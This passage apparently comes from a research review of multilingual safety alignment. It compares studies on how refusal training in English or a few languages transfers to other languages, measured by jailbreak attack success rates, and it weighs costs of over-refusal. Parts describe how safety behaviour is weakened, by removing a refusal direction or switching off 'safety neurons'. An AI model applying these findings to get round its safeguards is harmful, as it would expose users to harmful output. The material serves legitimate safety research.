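Some of the strongest early evidence of transfer came from a related problem. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tried to stop models from continuing a prompt with toxic text. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss for each pair is

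−log σ(β · [log (P(y⁺|x) / P₀(y⁺|x)) − log (P(y⁻|x) / P₀(y⁻|x))])

P is the model in training, P₀ is the model before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the rejected answer less likely, relative to P₀.

All 24,576 training pairs were in English. The researchers then tested the models in 17 languages, sampling 25 short continuations of each prompt. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

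In mGPT, toxicity fell more in languages with higher sentence retrieval accuracy (correlation 0.73). Because the comparison covers so few languages, the usual 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.4 to 0.9. Neither of the main refusal experiments below, RefusEU and LASA, repeats this comparison. The closest later test is Liu and Niehues's work on slot filling, where Qwen 2.5 improved with no rise in average retrieval accuracy.

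Li and colleagues found 36 neurons in mGPT that promote toxic words in several languages, and turning them down reduced toxicity in all 17 languages tested. Refusal may transfer less easily than this reduction in toxicity, because a model has to recognise that a request is harmful to refuse it, but can suppress a kind of output without understanding the prompt. The study also included no languages with very little text, because the tool that scored toxicity doesn't support them.

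### Training on more languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested how much the choice of training languages affects refusal. Their dataset, RefusEU, has 2,889 harmful training prompts in each of 12 European languages. Each prompt is paired with a preferred answer that refuses and a rejected answer that complies. They started from 8B and 70B Llama models whose refusal direction other developers had removed, trained them with DPO on different sets of languages, and tested each resulting model on 1,400 harmful prompts per language.

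The table gives average attack success rates. The upper tier is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the lower tier is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | 8B, upper tier | 8B, lower tier | 70B, upper tier | 70B, lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Upper tier only | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
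| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

Broader language coverage helped the 70B model. Attack success in Slovenian was 19.8% after English-only training, 11.1% after training on the upper tier and 1.5% when the data included Slovenian. For the 8B model, adding the lower tier to the training data raised attack success in those languages. The paper reports that the balanced set of 12 languages worked best at both sizes, but its table shows that average attack success for the 8B model was 3.5% with the balanced set and 2.5% with English alone. The balanced set also had 12 times as many examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data.

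The 8B model often refused in the wrong language. After English-only training, 23% of its answers to Slovak prompts were in Slovak, down from 74% before. An English refusal counts as correct under the definition of refusal error, although it may be useless to the person who asked.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. The attack success rate averaged 3.2% in the training language and 10.3% in the other eleven. Training on English gave the lowest average in the other languages, 2.7%, and training on Latvian gave the highest, 22.0%.

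The paper reports that related languages behave alike. The project page by NASK, the Polish research institute behind the dataset, calls the results strongly correlated for Polish and Czech, and for Portuguese and Spanish. Neither gives a coefficient, but one can be calculated from the table of single-language runs. Across the 12 training languages, the correlation is 0.94 for Polish and Czech and 0.97 for Portuguese and Spanish. But it is also 0.97 for Polish and Portuguese, which are much less closely related. Most of the correlation arises because some training languages, such as Latvian, gave poor results everywhere.

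Direct transfer is better evidence that relatedness between languages has an effect. The model trained on Spanish had its lowest held-out attack success rate in Portuguese, at 1.9%, and the model trained on Portuguese had its lowest in Spanish, at 2.1%. But the model trained on Polish did no better in Czech, also a related language (5.6%), than in Spanish (4.7%) or Portuguese (5.3%).

These experiments probably overstate how well refusal transfers when a model learns it for the first time. The original models had already learned to refuse in several languages, and removing one direction may leave the rest of what they learned intact. Wang and colleagues found that a single refusal direction affects many languages, so English training could restore refusal in all of them by rebuilding that direction.

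### Choosing training languages by cluster

A developer who can afford training data in only a few languages has to decide which ones. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, made this choice for a guard model, which labels text as safe or unsafe. They built it on XLM-R, whose pretraining covered 100 languages, and chose the training languages as follows:

1. Translate MultiJail into all 100 languages.
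2. Average XLM-R's hidden states over the tokens of each sentence, then over all sentences, to get one vector per language.
3. Use k-means, which groups nearby points, to divide the 100 vectors into eight clusters.
4. Pick one or two languages with plentiful data from each cluster, for a total of 13.

It is unclear why Bansal and Mishra used eight clusters. They say they chose the number with "maximal inertia", but inertia measures the spread within clusters and is highest when there is only one cluster.

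CREST is a guard model trained on translations of about 30,000 labelled English examples. It supports 100 languages, but the main test of low-resource transfer covers 11 that were absent from the training data. The larger version averaged an F1 score of 84.8 in those 11 languages, compared with 86.3 in English. CREST's Swahili result is not evidence of transfer, because Swahili is one of the 13 training languages.

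A smaller experiment tested whether clusters matter. On Indic languages, a guard trained on Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained on Chinese scored 82.7. On East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained guard led by only 0.8 points. Bansal and Mishra did not compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen at random, a comparison that would show whether clustering is better than using a varied set.

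Their comparison with target-language training is the most useful result for the bound. In Sindhi, a guard trained on Hindi scored 86.1 and one trained on Sindhi scored 85.6. In Assamese, the scores were 83.9 and 84.7. A single rule can therefore do about as well as one trained for the target language, which suggests that differences between these languages contribute little to λ*.

But both the training and test data were translations that kept their English labels, so the experiment excludes conditional shift by design. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a benchmark that reflects local norms, the larger guard scored only 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4.

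### Reading harmfulness from a middle layer

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, left the choice of languages alone and changed where in the model the decision is made. Their method looks for a layer at which hidden states depend more on meaning than on language:

1. Translate the same prompts into several languages and record their hidden states at every layer.
2. Group the hidden states by meaning, so that each group contains the translations of one prompt, and compute the silhouette score. Then do the same with the hidden states grouped by language.
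3. Choose the layer where the score for meaning exceeds the score for language by the most.
4. Train a small classifier on that layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.
5. Train the model to use the classifier's verdict. When the classifier detects harm, the system inserts a note telling the model to refuse in the user's language.

For a single hidden state, the silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

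where a is its average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The method chose layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The headline result is a fall in average attack success on Llama from 24.7% to 2.8% across ten languages, three of which (English, Chinese and Korean) were in the training data. The figures below separate those three from the seven held-out languages, and average results on MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. KTO and ORPO are alternatives to DPO, and each is the best of the six other training methods on the held-out languages for the model it is listed under.

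| Model and training | Three training languages | Seven held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 23.0% | 25.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KTO | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LASA | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 8.0% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ORPO | 0.7% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LASA | 0.3% | 5.6% |

Ordinary preference training in three languages accounts for most of the improvement in the other seven, and LASA removes part of the remaining attack success. Its advantage is largest in Swahili on Qwen, where it reduced attack success on MultiJail from 56% to 13%, while the six other methods left it between 44% and 57%. On HarmBench, LASA reduced it from 86% to 25%. Nearly all the reported percentages are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 prompts per language. With that many prompts, a 95% interval around the 13% would be about 8% to 21%.

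The classifier's performance depends on the choice of layer. When Yang and colleagues trained it on Llama's last layer instead, average attack success was 8.0%, worse than the 4.4% for KTO. Performance also depends on the quality of the encoding. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's Swahili score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and then levelled off. The fitted curve has an R² of 0.988, but it has three free parameters and is based on only a handful of models.

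LASA also shows how loose the bound can be. Linear probes can identify the language almost perfectly at layer 14 of the same Llama model, which makes the bound for all linear classifiers vacuous. Yet a classifier trained at that layer on three languages helped keep attack success in seven others below 4%. The bound must hold even for classifiers that refuse everything in one language, and training did not produce one.

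LASA depends on the request's meaning being available at that layer. It reduced attack success from 33% to 11% on harmful requests rewritten in emoji with an indirect meaning that the model had to work out, but ordinary ORPO training reduced it to 4%.

### The margin between harmful and harmless prompts

LASA relies on separation that the model already has. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (ICML 2026) presents a training method meant to increase it. The method uses each example's margin gap as its training signal. The margin is roughly how far harmful prompts lie from the region that harmless prompts occupy, and the margin gap is how much smaller this distance is in another language than in English. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the method reduced attack success in low-resource languages to near zero.

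The abstract describes the margin gap as "strongly correlated" with attack success but gives no coefficient. Even a very strong correlation would not show whether missed refusals come from poor calibration or poor representation. In the two-Gaussian example, one drop in harmful prompts' scores both increases the overlap between the classes and pushes most harmful prompts below the threshold.

The correlation may also depend on how researchers measure separation, because Wang and colleagues' silhouette scores did not explain which languages fail.

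### Why these results do not contradict the impossibility theorems

The impossibility results concern training that matches the overall distributions of two languages, and none of these methods does that. LASA selects a layer where pretraining has already placed translations close together, and it trains no encoder to make the languages match. CREST uses the distance between average hidden states only to choose training languages. The margin method compares each example's margin with English and does not try to match the rest of the distribution.

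Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, match meanings most directly. They add a loss that makes the hidden states of a prompt's translations point in the same direction. The loss requires translated prompts but no target-language answers. The translations show which points in one domain correspond to which points in the other, information that Zhao and colleagues' counterexample lacks. But hidden states that point in the same direction can still differ in length. If a Swahili hidden state is half as long as its English counterpart, its harmfulness score is also half as large, so it could fall below a positive threshold that the English prompt exceeds.

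*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) comes closer to aligning classes. It computes a weight edit that maps harmful prompts in low-resource languages to the activations of harmful English prompts that the model handles safely. A constraint derived from harmless data is meant to keep the edit from affecting ordinary requests. The constraint protects harmless prompts that resemble those in the data, but it may not cover the activations of hard negatives.

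The penalty for unequal class proportions could not appear in these tests, because every prompt in MultiJail, HarmBench and RefusEU's test set is harmful.

### Neurons shared between languages

Transfer would be easier to explain if a model used the same components to refuse in several languages. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such components in the attention layers, where each "neuron" is one row or column of a weight matrix. They ranked the neurons by how much switching each one off changed the model's output, once on 802 jailbreak prompts and once on 1,000 ordinary prompts. A language's safety neurons are those in the top 3% for jailbreak prompts but not for ordinary prompts. Its shared safety neurons are those that are also safety neurons in English.

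Switching off each language's safety neurons raised the average attack success rate on MultiJail from 20% to 52% in Qwen3-8B and from 31% to 67% in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off random neurons raised it by less than 3 points. Switching off only the shared safety neurons had a smaller effect in languages other than English, raising the rate from 22% to 34% in Qwen and from 35% to 41% in Llama. The paper calls the two effects comparable, but in Llama the rise was about 6 points for shared neurons and 36 for all safety neurons. Switching off equally influential neurons unrelated to safety would be a stricter control than switching off random ones.

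The researchers then trained only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of the weights, on the 802 prompts with refusals in English and other languages. The main results cover languages in the training data, but a separate experiment left out Thai, Afrikaans, Korean, Nepali and Bengali one at a time. The success rate of attacks on Llama in the omitted language fell from 36% to 8%, averaged over the five languages and two benchmarks. In Bengali, it fell from 69% to 14% without Bengali training data, and to 3% with it. These are strong transfer results, although the training data for the Bengali test included Nepali, a related language.

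Training on high-resource data alone, which in this paper includes English but not Chinese, was much less reliable. It reduced Llama's average attack success on AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful instructions, from 30% to 7%, but raised Gemma 2 9B's from 8% to 43%. Low source error after English training therefore doesn't guarantee improvement in other languages, even when training changes only neurons that matter for refusal in English.

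The choice of neurons helped, but the data may have mattered more. Training the same number of random neurons on the full multilingual data reduced Llama's rate on AdvBench-x to 5%, compared with 0.2% for the chosen neurons and 0.3% for training all weights. LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices, appears to do badly on MultiJail, but its reported results for Gemma and Llama are identical to two decimal places on both benchmarks, which suggests a copying error.

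### Reward models in low-resource languages

Adding a language to the training data helps only if the labels are good. Many developers use a reward model, which scores answers so that training can favour the better ones. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, by Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, reviews 207 studies and reports that reward models are only 49–50% accurate in low-resource languages. Picking the better of two answers at random would be 50% accurate.

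Suppose a reward model makes the wrong choice at random on a share η of pairs, and a rule disagrees with the right choices on a share ε. The rule's measured error is then

η + (1 − 2η) · ε

At η = 0.5, this is 0.5 for every rule, so no amount of training data can distinguish good rules from bad ones. At η = 0.4, the differences between rules shrink to a fifth of their true size, so detecting them takes about 25 times as many pairs.

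The upper bound uses true source error, but a developer can measure error only against the reward model's choices. If those choices are wrong on half of the Hausa pairs, the measured error doesn't indicate the true error in Hausa, and counting Hausa as a source language doesn't make the bound more useful. The talk slides by Lucas and colleagues describe modest differences between languages in base models and a much wider gap after alignment, as one would expect if safety training had a useful signal in English and almost none in other languages.

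Developers can avoid the problem when they already know the right answer. RefusEU needs no reward model because every prompt is harmful and every preferred answer is a refusal. A manual check of 1,200 sampled preferred answers, read in machine translation, found that all were safe refusals. *MPO* (2025) takes its training signal from the model's own preference between safe and unsafe answers, because multilingual preference data vary in quality. Neither approach helps much with prompts on which cultures disagree, where a developer most needs reliable judgements in the target language.

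### Harmless prompts and general ability

Most of these experiments measure missed refusals much more thoroughly than over-refusal. RefusEU and the shared-neuron study also trained only on harmful prompts paired with refusals, so training would not penalise a model for refusing everything. LASA's training data included ordinary requests as well, which makes indiscriminate refusal less likely.

| Study | General ability after training | Over-refusal |
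|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Less fluent text; BLOOM-7.1B's benchmark scores changed by under a point | Not applicable to text continuation |
| RefusEU | Average Global MMLU scores fell by about 0.3 points or less | No dedicated test |
| CREST | Does not change the chat model | XSTest, F1 of 69.8 |
| LASA | Average scores slightly higher | No dedicated test |
| Margin gap | Abstract reports strong general performance | None reported in the abstract |
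| Shared neurons | Mathematics and knowledge scores rose slightly or fell by less than a point | Examples only |

XSTest has 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 61.5. CREST's F1 of 69.8 is only 8.3 points higher. If CREST caught 90% of the unsafe prompts, this score would mean it also flagged about 54% of the safe ones.

RefusEU includes a small test of ordinary writing tasks, in which a model graded answers from 1 to 5 for correctness. In the lower-tier languages, the 70B model's score fell from 4.15 to 3.31 after training on all 12 languages. This was the lowest score among the four training sets, even though the same model had the lowest attack success. Some of the decline could be over-refusal, but the scores don't distinguish refusals from poor answers. The scores also need checking, because the 8B model's fluency and correctness tables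 contain the same six numbers for one condition.

General benchmarks can reveal extreme over-refusal. In the shared-neuron study, training all of Gemma's weights reduced its MMLU score from 79% to 13%. Guessing would score 25% because MMLU questions have four options, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer, possibly because it refused. But these benchmarks can miss milder over-refusal, since a model can keep its MMLU score and still refuse harmless requests, such as explaining how to kill a Python process.

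A small amount of over-refusal can add more to refusal error than a large drop in attack success removes. If 6% of prompts are harmful, missing 4% of them adds only 0.24 percentage points to refusal error, while refusing 5% of harmless prompts adds 4.7 points.
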